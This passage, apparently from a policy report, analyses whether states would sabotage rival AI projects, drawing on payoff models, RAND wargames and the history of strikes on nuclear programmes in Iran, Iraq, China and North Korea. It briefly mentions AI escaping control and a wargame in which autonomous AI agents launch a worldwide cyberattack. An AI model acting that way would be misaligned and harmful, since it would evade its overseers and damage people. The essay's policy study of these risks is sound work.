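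His last extension adds dangers that both countries share, such as AI escaping control or dangerous systems spreading to others. As these dangers accumulate, they could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. But that depends on how the two governments think sabotage affects the danger. A sabotaged project can't run out of control, at least for a while, so a government that fears loss of control and doesn't expect its rival to stop may see sabotage as safer.

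### Temptation or mistrust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion from assumptions that sound at least as alarming. They suppose that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but they also imply that a race would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. A rival with the same beliefs would have strong reason to stop the American project, so higher stakes make trying to win more dangerous.

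Katzke and Futerman therefore see the race as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each state prefers restraint if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other won't show restraint. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, uses nuclear weapons to show how a stag hunt differs from a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state loses 1 by building the bomb, and can take 2 from its rival if it alone has the bomb. A state that builds alone ends up with 1 and its rival with −2, while both end up with −1 if they both build. Each state then does better by building whatever the other does, which makes building a prisoner's dilemma. Using the bomb is usually a stag hunt, because neither side wants to fire at a rival that will hold its fire.

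A shared danger can turn the first table into a trust dilemma. Let w be the loss that each country suffers if either one sabotages, from a wider war or a catastrophe in the hurried race that follows. If w is more than 2, holding back is the best answer to a rival that holds back, but sabotage is still the best answer to sabotage. A state should hold back only if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above

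2 / w

so if w is 3, it has to be at least two thirds sure, and if w is 10, one fifth is enough. The 2 is the advantage of sabotage over restraint. With wonder weapons that advantage is 6, and a state that expects a loss of 10 has to be 60% sure of its rival. High stakes therefore make trust harder to justify if they come from the prize, and easier if they come from the shared danger.

Another small change removes the need for trust. If a second saboteur adds as much danger as the first, both countries lose 2w when both sabotage. When w is more than 2, each then does better by not sabotaging, whatever the other does. Which version is more realistic depends on whether adding a second reckless project to the first would make a catastrophe much more likely, and nobody knows that.

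*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) works from the pessimistic version. It first considers a nuclear first strike that has a chance π of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, costs I to launch, and brings losses of D if it fails. The strike is worth making only if its value when it succeeds exceeds

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If I is 1 and D is 100, a strike that is 90% likely to succeed has to be worth more than about 12. That threshold rises to 102 at 50% and 910 at 10%. An attack is unattractive at nearly any stakes when the victim can almost certainly retaliate, and the threshold is higher the more destructive the war would be.

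In the AI race, by contrast, waiting is not safe, because the state that comes second gets almost nothing if the leader's AI works as intended and suffers the full disaster if it doesn't. Let p be the chance that the leader's project ends in disaster, D the harm from that disaster, V the prize and I the cost of racing. In a simplified model, racing ahead is worth (1 − p)V − pD − I, and letting a rival race ahead is worth −pD. The expected harm, pD, is the same in both cases, so its size doesn't discourage racing. This assumes that the rival will certainly race if the first state waits. If the rival would wait too, the first state could avoid the disaster by waiting, and the size of D would matter again.

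In the model, a state acts by building first, not by bombing its rival. The model also assumes that the winner dominates completely and that the loser can't retaliate. James Fearon, whose earlier work explains the commitment problem, disputes both assumptions in essays published by Perry World House and RAND. He thinks AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one blow or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test either plan in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, keep systems off networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a state with an enormous lead in AI couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, a state can survive coming second, so it has less reason to launch a preventive attack, and the victim of an attack could still retaliate.

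*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause, and the outcome changes as the costs cross certain thresholds. In a RAND model that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, each government chooses only whether to accelerate, based on how it perceives the benefits and risks. The predictions in all this work depend on the assumed payoffs. The models are good for working out which beliefs would make sabotage attractive, but they can't establish which of those beliefs governments hold.

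The games also largely leave out economic pressure. The RAND summary of Root's paper mentions cooperation, sabotage and pre-emptive strikes, and none of the other games includes sanctions as a separate move. This omission is serious because a state that can only cooperate or sabotage will seem more willing to sabotage than one with a milder option.

The first table can include sanctions as a halfway step. Suppose each step of hostility, from restraint to sanctions and from sanctions to sabotage, adds 1 to the payoff of the state that takes it and subtracts 2 from its rival's. These are a state's payoffs before counting any risk of war.

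| A state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival imposes sanctions | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Impose sanctions | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Sabotage is still the best choice in every column. But suppose that any sabotage carries a risk of war that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5, and sanctions carry no such risk. If sanctions (the middle row) weren't an option, sabotaging a state that holds back would be worth 3.5, against 3 for restraint, so both would still sabotage. With sanctions available, sabotaging a state that imposes them is worth 1.5, against 2 for replying with sanctions, so mutual sanctions can last. Full restraint can't, because each side gains by imposing sanctions on a rival that holds back.

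Mutual sanctions look quite like the chip bans and rare-earth controls that Washington and Beijing have used against each other. That outcome isn't guaranteed, since mutual sabotage is also stable if each side expects it of the other. If wonder weapons raised the reward for sabotage by 4, the risk of war would have to lower each side's payoff by more than 5, instead of more than 1, to keep them at sanctions.

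### What people did in simulated crises

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which participants playing the president's senior advisers faced a question close to this one. One participant played the National Security Advisor and led the discussion. The group first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI and asked for direct government support.

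The participants disagreed about what the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who expected a first-mover advantage argued for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their views on this also affected how seriously they considered options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up their own country's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

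This is the most direct evidence on whether people become more willing to escalate when they believe the stakes are decisive, and it suggests they do. The kind of stakes also seems to matter, since fear of China's success and fear of AI itself pushed participants in different directions. But the published takeaways don't mention anyone recommending bombing China, and an option that "could undermine" stability might be a secret crash programme rather than an attack.

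Predd and colleagues didn't assign beliefs to participants, so people who were already hawkish may have been more inclined both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favour tough measures. The participants advised an American president, and no team had to decide how China would respond. With only six runs, even if no group had chosen an attack, the result would be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with groups choosing one up to 39% of the time.

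These problems are common. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that most wargames described as analytic haven't run enough control games or properly measured how far their results could be due to chance. The article still defends games as a way to study decisions that nobody wants to observe in real life, because players' choices have consequences. It argues that games are valuable partly because they show how players reason, especially when a game runs only once or twice. By that standard, the useful finding from Two Moonshots is that participants justified their choice of response by their beliefs about first-mover advantage, as the theory predicts.

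In an earlier study, from 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games that randomly varied what players knew about a rival's military AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that the rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. Randomisation makes this a better test of cause and effect than Two Moonshots, but the study concerned better military software, a much smaller prize than sole control of superintelligence. The trial was also small, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

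A game with rival teams comes closer to an actual race. In Intelligence Rising, players typically form four teams representing governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes resort to military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They also said that this concern had been rising over time. This fits Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation that the losing side will be the one to attack. But "sometimes" may mean a small share of games. The players had also come to play a game about the dangers of an AI race, and its rules determine how fast AI improves and how much attacks achieve.

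The victim of an attack might also not know who was responsible. Another exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, Robot Insurgency, simulated a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents acting on their own. In four runs, the people playing the president's advisers found that they couldn't choose an international response without knowing who was behind the attack. A government whose training run had been secretly sabotaged would face the same problem. It might do nothing, which would keep the peace, or it might blame the wrong country.

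### Weakening the motive to attack

If states would attack out of fear of a rival's breakthrough, governments could try to reduce that fear or make an attack less rewarding. In an essay for Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller sorts the options into three groups. A state can harden, hide or duplicate its AI projects so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed. It can threaten to retaliate. It can also reassure its rivals, for instance by being more open or sharing technology, so that they prefer peace.

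A state can't reliably punish an attacker it hasn't identified, so threats of retaliation are least credible against covert attacks, the kind a rival is most likely to choose. Protecting a project works against unknown attackers too, but concealing it makes reassurance harder, because a rival that can't see the project may assume the worst. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the technology can actually do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the same collection that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons, even if, as Fearon argues, neutralising them were impossible.

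Mazarr calls his alternative to MAIM "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would cooperate where both feel threatened, such as on terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Washington would also show restraint with its new capabilities, to avoid seeming intent on subjugating others. The main element is making the AI industry and much of the rest of society more resilient, including power grids, emergency services and people's ability to work without computers. This fits his expectation that AI will bring a series of separate dangers, many of them from terrorists and malfunctioning systems, which no strike on a Chinese data centre would prevent.

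Frelinger and Mueller start from similar worries but offer China less. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond, and a state whose forces can do this doesn't have to fire as soon as it sees a warning that may be false. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments like this that steadied the Cold War. Their Rideout strategy relies on resilience and aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, so unlike a treaty it doesn't depend on China's agreement. For the same reason, it gives China no new assurance about how the United States would use a breakthrough.

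Resilience may therefore do more to protect the country that has it than to prevent war. A resilient United States would have less reason to attack China, and China would have less to gain from attacking American projects that were hard to damage. But if the American government feared sabotage less, it might race harder, and Beijing would see a well-defended project pulling ahead. The promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes would reassure Beijing only if it believed them.

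The speed of AI development might matter as much as the defences. Sarah Kreps argues in the Perry World House and RAND collection that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states can't judge each other's progress or intentions. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer, because it would shorten this period and give both sides a shared understanding of the risks. Brundage in effect replies that speed is the problem, because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a government that fears an attack has good reasons to be secretive. A fast and secret race would keep the uncertainty and leave less time to correct mistakes.

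Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection, think ordinary arms control would fail for data centres that serve both civilian and military users, because inspectors would have to look into each country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, to distinguish military AI from civilian AI. If it worked, an attacker could avoid hitting a military system by accident, and a state could show that a new data centre was commercial. It would help less with superintelligence, which could begin as a commercial model and become a military asset after training.

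The fear these plans are meant to calm may, for now, be weaker than the theory assumes. Mazarr reports that neither side seems to expect a single decisive moment. American officials and AI leaders believe they are ahead and can stay there, and most accounts of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual contest in which using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. Governments would find it easier to build defences and exchange assurances while they still think this way, because a government convinced that its rival was about to win might take the rival's new fortifications as proof.

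## When have states gone from sanctions to sabotage and strikes over nuclear programmes?

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for a technology that might leave one state defenceless against another. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey from about 2012, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites in countries without nuclear weapons, and describes others that governments planned and then abandoned. Economic pressure came first in only a few of these cases. Iran is the longest and best documented of those few.

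### Sanctions and a computer worm

Iran says that its nuclear work is peaceful. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need a share below 5%, while a bomb needs about 90%. In 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching, and imposed sanctions that December when Iran refused.

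Iran kept adding centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to The New York Times, President George W. Bush saw that sanctions were not stopping this and wanted an option between accepting an Iranian bomb and going to war. He approved a sabotage campaign with Israel that produced the computer worm Stuxnet, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. US officials also hoped the campaign would persuade Israel not to bomb the enrichment plant at Natanz, so the sabotage was partly a substitute for a strike.

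Natanz had no internet connection, so Stuxnet had to get in on infected portable drives. It targeted the controllers that ran the centrifuges and changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Between May 2009 and January 2010, the number of centrifuges in use fell from 4,920 to 3,772, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000.

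American officials said the worm had set Iran back 18 months to two years. That is hard to believe, because IAEA figures show that Natanz's output of low-enriched uranium rose over the same months. The officials could still be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, but nobody can check that.

After Stuxnet, the pressure on Iran became economic again, and much heavier. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and Iran's oil exports fell by about half. The threshold model predicts this response when those imposing sanctions can still make them harsher.

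### An agreement and its collapse

In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. In return for relief from sanctions, it agreed to give up most of its centrifuges, accept closer inspection, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, with enrichment of at most 3.67%. The Obama administration estimated that the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

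Although the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, President Trump left the agreement in May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups Iran supported. Bush had complained that sanctions failed to stop enrichment, whereas Trump thought the previous sanctions had won too few concessions and restored them to get more.

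Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them. Sabotage also resumed. An explosion damaged a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, and gunmen killed Iran's best-known nuclear weapons scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, that November. Another explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021. Iran blamed Israel for the killing and the second explosion.

Iran's parliament responded to the killing with a law that required enrichment to 20%. Two days after the power cut, the government announced that it would enrich to 60%, which takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran might have done this anyway to gain leverage in talks, but the sabotage gave it a public justification, and it was closer to a bomb after the campaign than before.

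### June 2025 and after

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% by 13 June 2025. The agency estimates that about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for about ten. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in almost twenty years, and Israel attacked the next day.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could build a weapon within months. American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. On 22 June the United States bombed Natanz, a site at Isfahan and the enrichment plant Iran had built inside a mountain at Fordow. A ceasefire followed two days later.

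Sanctions had badly damaged Iran's economy but had not made it give up enrichment altogether, which Trump now demanded. He had given Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and Israel attacked on the 61st, two days before the next round of talks. Diplomacy was still under way, but the deadline had passed and Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium had been growing during the negotiations.

The estimates of the delay differed widely:

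| Who made the estimate | Setback to Iran's programme |
|---|---|
| President Trump | Key sites "obliterated" |
| Pentagon spokesman | Up to two years |
| Head of the CIA | Years to rebuild several key sites |
| Early Pentagon intelligence assessment, leaked to the press | A few months |
| Head of the IAEA | Some enrichment could resume within months |

Some of these people were measuring different things. Rebuilding what the bombs had destroyed would take years, but enriching existing uranium a little further would take only the stockpile and a few working groups of centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran could say where the stockpile was. The bombing led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA in July, and the agency's inspectors left. They had been the best source of information about the plants, and for months the agency could not verify what remained.

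Economic pressure increased after the attack, when Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the UN sanctions in September 2025. Within days of the first strikes, Chellaney (2025) wrote in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that Israel might have made an Iranian bomb inevitable. "Inevitable" goes too far, since a government whose air defences have just failed may also decide that another attempt to build a bomb would fare no better.

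By 1 March 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again, and Iran was hitting data centres in the Gulf. This was eight months after the ceasefire, though the Pentagon had estimated that the earlier strikes set Iran's nuclear programme back two years. Either the two governments did not trust that estimate or they wanted more than a delay.

### What the attack on Osirak set off

Israel had no trade with Iraq to cut off. In the late 1970s it tried to stop France from supplying Iraq with the Osirak research reactor. In 1979 an explosion widely blamed on Israel damaged parts of the reactor in a French port. Iranian jets slightly damaged the reactor in 1980, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981.

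The raid succeeded by the standard of Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, who said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* explains that his government also wanted to strike before the reactor began running, because destroying it later could have caused a nuclear meltdown.

Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the Osirak raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

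*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center summary for policymakers, says Iraq did not intend to use the Osirak reactor to make plutonium for weapons, but to teach its scientists skills they would need if Iraq later acquired a more suitable reactor. If so, Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak delayed one possible route to the bomb and gave Saddam Hussein a reason to speed up another. Nobody can know whether he would have started a weapons programme without the raid, since he had other enemies. But it is hard to credit the raid with the whole decade in which Iraq had no bomb.

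Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is not worth it. A state halfway to making its own nuclear material could either rebuild or give up. One that has already mastered the process can rebuild quickly and has powerful people at home who want to, so an attack may speed up its programme. She calls this a plausible hypothesis and does not claim to have tested it.

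Syria fits the first group. Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007, before it was working, and Syria bulldozed the remains. Chellaney writes that the raid delayed Syria's ambitions without ending them, but Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, so the raid is probably the strongest example in favour of using force.

### Why the United States did not attack China

The United States had banned trade with China since 1950, so it had little economic pressure left to apply when it began to worry about a Chinese bomb. The Soviet Union was the main supplier to China's nuclear programme, but it began to withdraw its help in 1959. China continued alone and tested a bomb in 1964.

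President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified papers to show that his administration did much more than talk about stopping China's nuclear programme. One official remembered Kennedy musing about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese sites. In April 1963 the military chiefs listed possible measures ranging from diplomacy and propaganda through sabotage, blockade and air attack to a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic because China might not keep promises made under pressure and would probably retaliate. He thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

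Kennedy therefore sought Soviet help. In July 1963 his envoy, Averell Harriman, was to ask whether Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against China or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and argued that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack.

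Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a few Chinese nuclear bombs would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could devastate China and China could not reach the United States. After reviewing the attack options in April 1964, he concluded that a strike would delay China's programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He judged that the threat was not serious enough to justify high military risks or great political damage.

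In the threshold model's terms, President Lyndon Johnson saw less value in stopping the project and greater drawbacks to force. Burr and Richelson could not establish that he read the full study, though a summary probably reached him. On 15 September 1964 he approved his advisers' recommendation to let the test happen rather than attack unprovoked and alone. They were willing to approach Moscow once more, but the Soviet ambassador again showed no interest. Johnson was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace.

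Even a president who wanted to attack would have had poor information. The CIA expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, and it suspected that there was a plutonium reactor at Baotou. But the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the agency thought was behind schedule. A raid on Baotou alone would have left that plant intact. On 15 October, the day before China tested its bomb, CIA scientists said that a test could come at any time but predicted one within six to eight months.

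Afterwards the United States and its allies tightened their controls on high technology that might help China's programme. In this case Washington considered force, rejected it, and was left with economic denial.

### North Korea and Taiwan

In 1994 North Korea was accused of hiding part of its nuclear work and was threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Clinton administration prepared UN sanctions while the Pentagon studied a strike on the reactor complex at Yongbyon. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, which made them a less safe alternative to force than the idea of an escalation ladder suggests.

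Fuhrmann attributes the US decision not to bomb North Korea partly to the expected military consequences. North Korean artillery could shell Seoul within minutes. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and in October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002 amid accusations that North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the country tested its first bomb in 2006. The eight-year freeze compares well with the delays that bombing has produced, though it also left North Korea's scientists in place.

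Taiwan's nuclear programme ended under pressure, without the use of force. It began after China's test, and Chiang Ching-kuo, who had proposed the raid on China's sites, led the government for much of the programme's life. The United States pressed Taiwan to stop in the 1970s. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA fled to the United States with evidence of the programme. The US government then demanded that Taiwan shut its largest research reactor, and Taiwan complied.

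Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons, protection against China and fuel for its power stations. It could not do without any of them, and it could give way to American pressure without strengthening an enemy. Drezner's argument about sanctions between friends predicts this result, and gives little reason to expect similar pressure to work on China.

### What the statistics show

The known cases are few. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear sites in a country without nuclear weapons. It uses statistical models to test what made such cases more likely.

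States have been more likely to turn to sabotage or strikes over a nuclear programme when they had a history of violent conflict with the target, the target was highly autocratic and the two states' foreign policy interests conflicted. The coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is very probably real but could be modest or huge. Fox and colleagues reproduced this result in 2020 with the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test the finding on new cases.

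Fuhrmann and Kreps found little support for the rival explanations that the prospect of retaliation or fear of international condemnation deters states. This supports the claim that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

Their second study, from 2011, examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime raids delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The raids that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb, which is when the legal case for attacking is weakest.

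Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, summarised both studies for general readers. They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, so the finding of a modest delay rests on two cases. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear work at one site, and the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor made France unwilling to help Iraq again. Fuhrmann and Kreps noted that Iran had several sites, probably including some secret ones, and enough of its own experts to rebuild.

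They also thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. In 2024 the two countries twice exchanged direct attacks, and in 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites. This one case fits their theory but can't prove it.

### Threat, retaliation or failed sanctions?

The main cases differ in what the attacker had tried beforehand and what it had to fear.

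| Case | Economic pressure beforehand | Feared response | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | General American embargo | Attack on Taiwan or American bases | No attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | None by Israel, which lobbied France | Limited, since Iraq was at war with Iran | Attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | Sanctions threatened | Shelling of Seoul and a general war | No attack |
| Syria, 2007 | None aimed at the secret reactor | Limited | Attack |
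| Iran, 2025 | Almost two decades of sanctions | Missiles, and attacks on oil shipping | Attack |

The failure of sanctions is the weakest of the three explanations. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria without having tried sanctions against either programme. The United States did not attack China after fourteen years of embargo. Iran is the only case in which a government went most of the way from economic pressure through sabotage to bombing, and even there it returned to milder measures for several years when the 2015 agreement seemed to offer more.

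A government can also be wrong about whether sanctions have failed. American and allied bombing damaged Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, and UN inspections and sanctions followed. In 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant because Iraq was obstructing the inspectors, one of the few attacks that openly enforced an existing obligation. The United States invaded in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. American investigators reported the next year that the programme had ended in 1991 and that they had found no concerted effort to restart it.

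Perceived threat better explains which programmes foreign war planners consider attacking. Israel never attacked Algeria, whose nuclear work also raised suspicions, and Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the absence of a major war between them. But threat alone does not explain who attacks. Kennedy feared China about as much as any leader in these cases feared an adversary, and Perry was ready to risk a war over North Korea, yet the United States attacked neither country.

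Fear of retaliation separates China and North Korea from Iraq and Syria. This conflicts with the statistical finding that the threat of retaliation doesn't deter, though perhaps less than it appears to. A study that counts serious consideration of an attack as well as actual attacks treats China in 1964 as a positive case, although Washington decided not to attack. The threat of retaliation may have little effect on whether officials plan an attack but a large effect on whether presidents approve it. Fuhrmann's later survey gives more weight to the consequences for the attacker, for both China and North Korea.

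Iran in 2025 is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The 2024 fighting made Israel feel more threatened, but Israel had also destroyed much of Iran's air defence and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had counted on to retaliate. Iran's stockpile was growing, and Trump's deadline had just passed. Sanctions had been failing for years, so their failure cannot explain why Israel attacked in 2025 instead of 2012 or 2021. The growing threat and the lower risk of attacking explain the timing better.

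The United States chose to accept China's bomb in 1964. In *Attacking Iran Won't Stop Nukes*, Fuhrmann and Kreps recommended the same approach if sanctions failed and Iran built a bomb, writing that threatening overwhelming retaliation for its use could be the best option.

### From reactors to data centres

The first difference from nuclear programmes is that private companies build the leading AI systems, and one of them could reach a dangerous capability without any government having decided to seek it. Mao decided in January 1955 that China would build a bomb, a decision that foreign spies could hope to discover and foreign governments could try to reverse. On the other hand, a government that wanted a deal on AI could restrain its companies by law without giving up a national weapons project.

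Civilian status has not protected nuclear sites. Israel bombed Osirak, which France had supplied for peaceful purposes under IAEA safeguards, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station. AI's general usefulness would affect bargaining more than targeting. Iran could buy reactor fuel abroad, so it could trade most of its enrichment for the right to sell oil. A country that gave up its most advanced AI work would lose something useful across its economy and army, so it would ask for far more in return.

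The 2015 agreement could limit Iran's stockpile to 300 kilograms of enriched uranium because inspectors can weigh uranium, and the amount a state has is a good indicator of how close it is to a bomb. The number of AI chips a state has is a much poorer guide to its AI capability, and copies of a trained model can't be weighed. The June 2025 strikes wrecked Iranian nuclear buildings, but inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium, which may have been somewhere else. Strikes on AI facilities could have a similar result because trained models are also portable.

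AI projects also move faster than nuclear programmes. Robert Johnson thought a delay of four or five years was too short to justify an attack on China. An attack on an AI project might gain only weeks or months, though a delay that short might matter more in such a fast field. Leading AI companies also resemble the advanced states Braut-Hegghammer describes, because they have the knowledge to rebuild and backers who want to. By her reasoning, an attack is more likely to spur them than to discourage them.

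Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although Australia, Britain, France and India all built or considered building a bomb. An attack on American AI companies would therefore have no precedent on his list of attacks.

The largest difference is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, while Fuhrmann and Kreps studied only targets that did not. In a separate statistical analysis, the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme at George Washington University, found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it approaches the bomb and drops sharply once it has one. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites during border fighting in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not.

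Fuhrmann records one case of a state attacking a nuclear-armed country's programme. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, and missed. The United States and its allies were already bombing Iraq, so it had less to lose than a government that would be starting a war.
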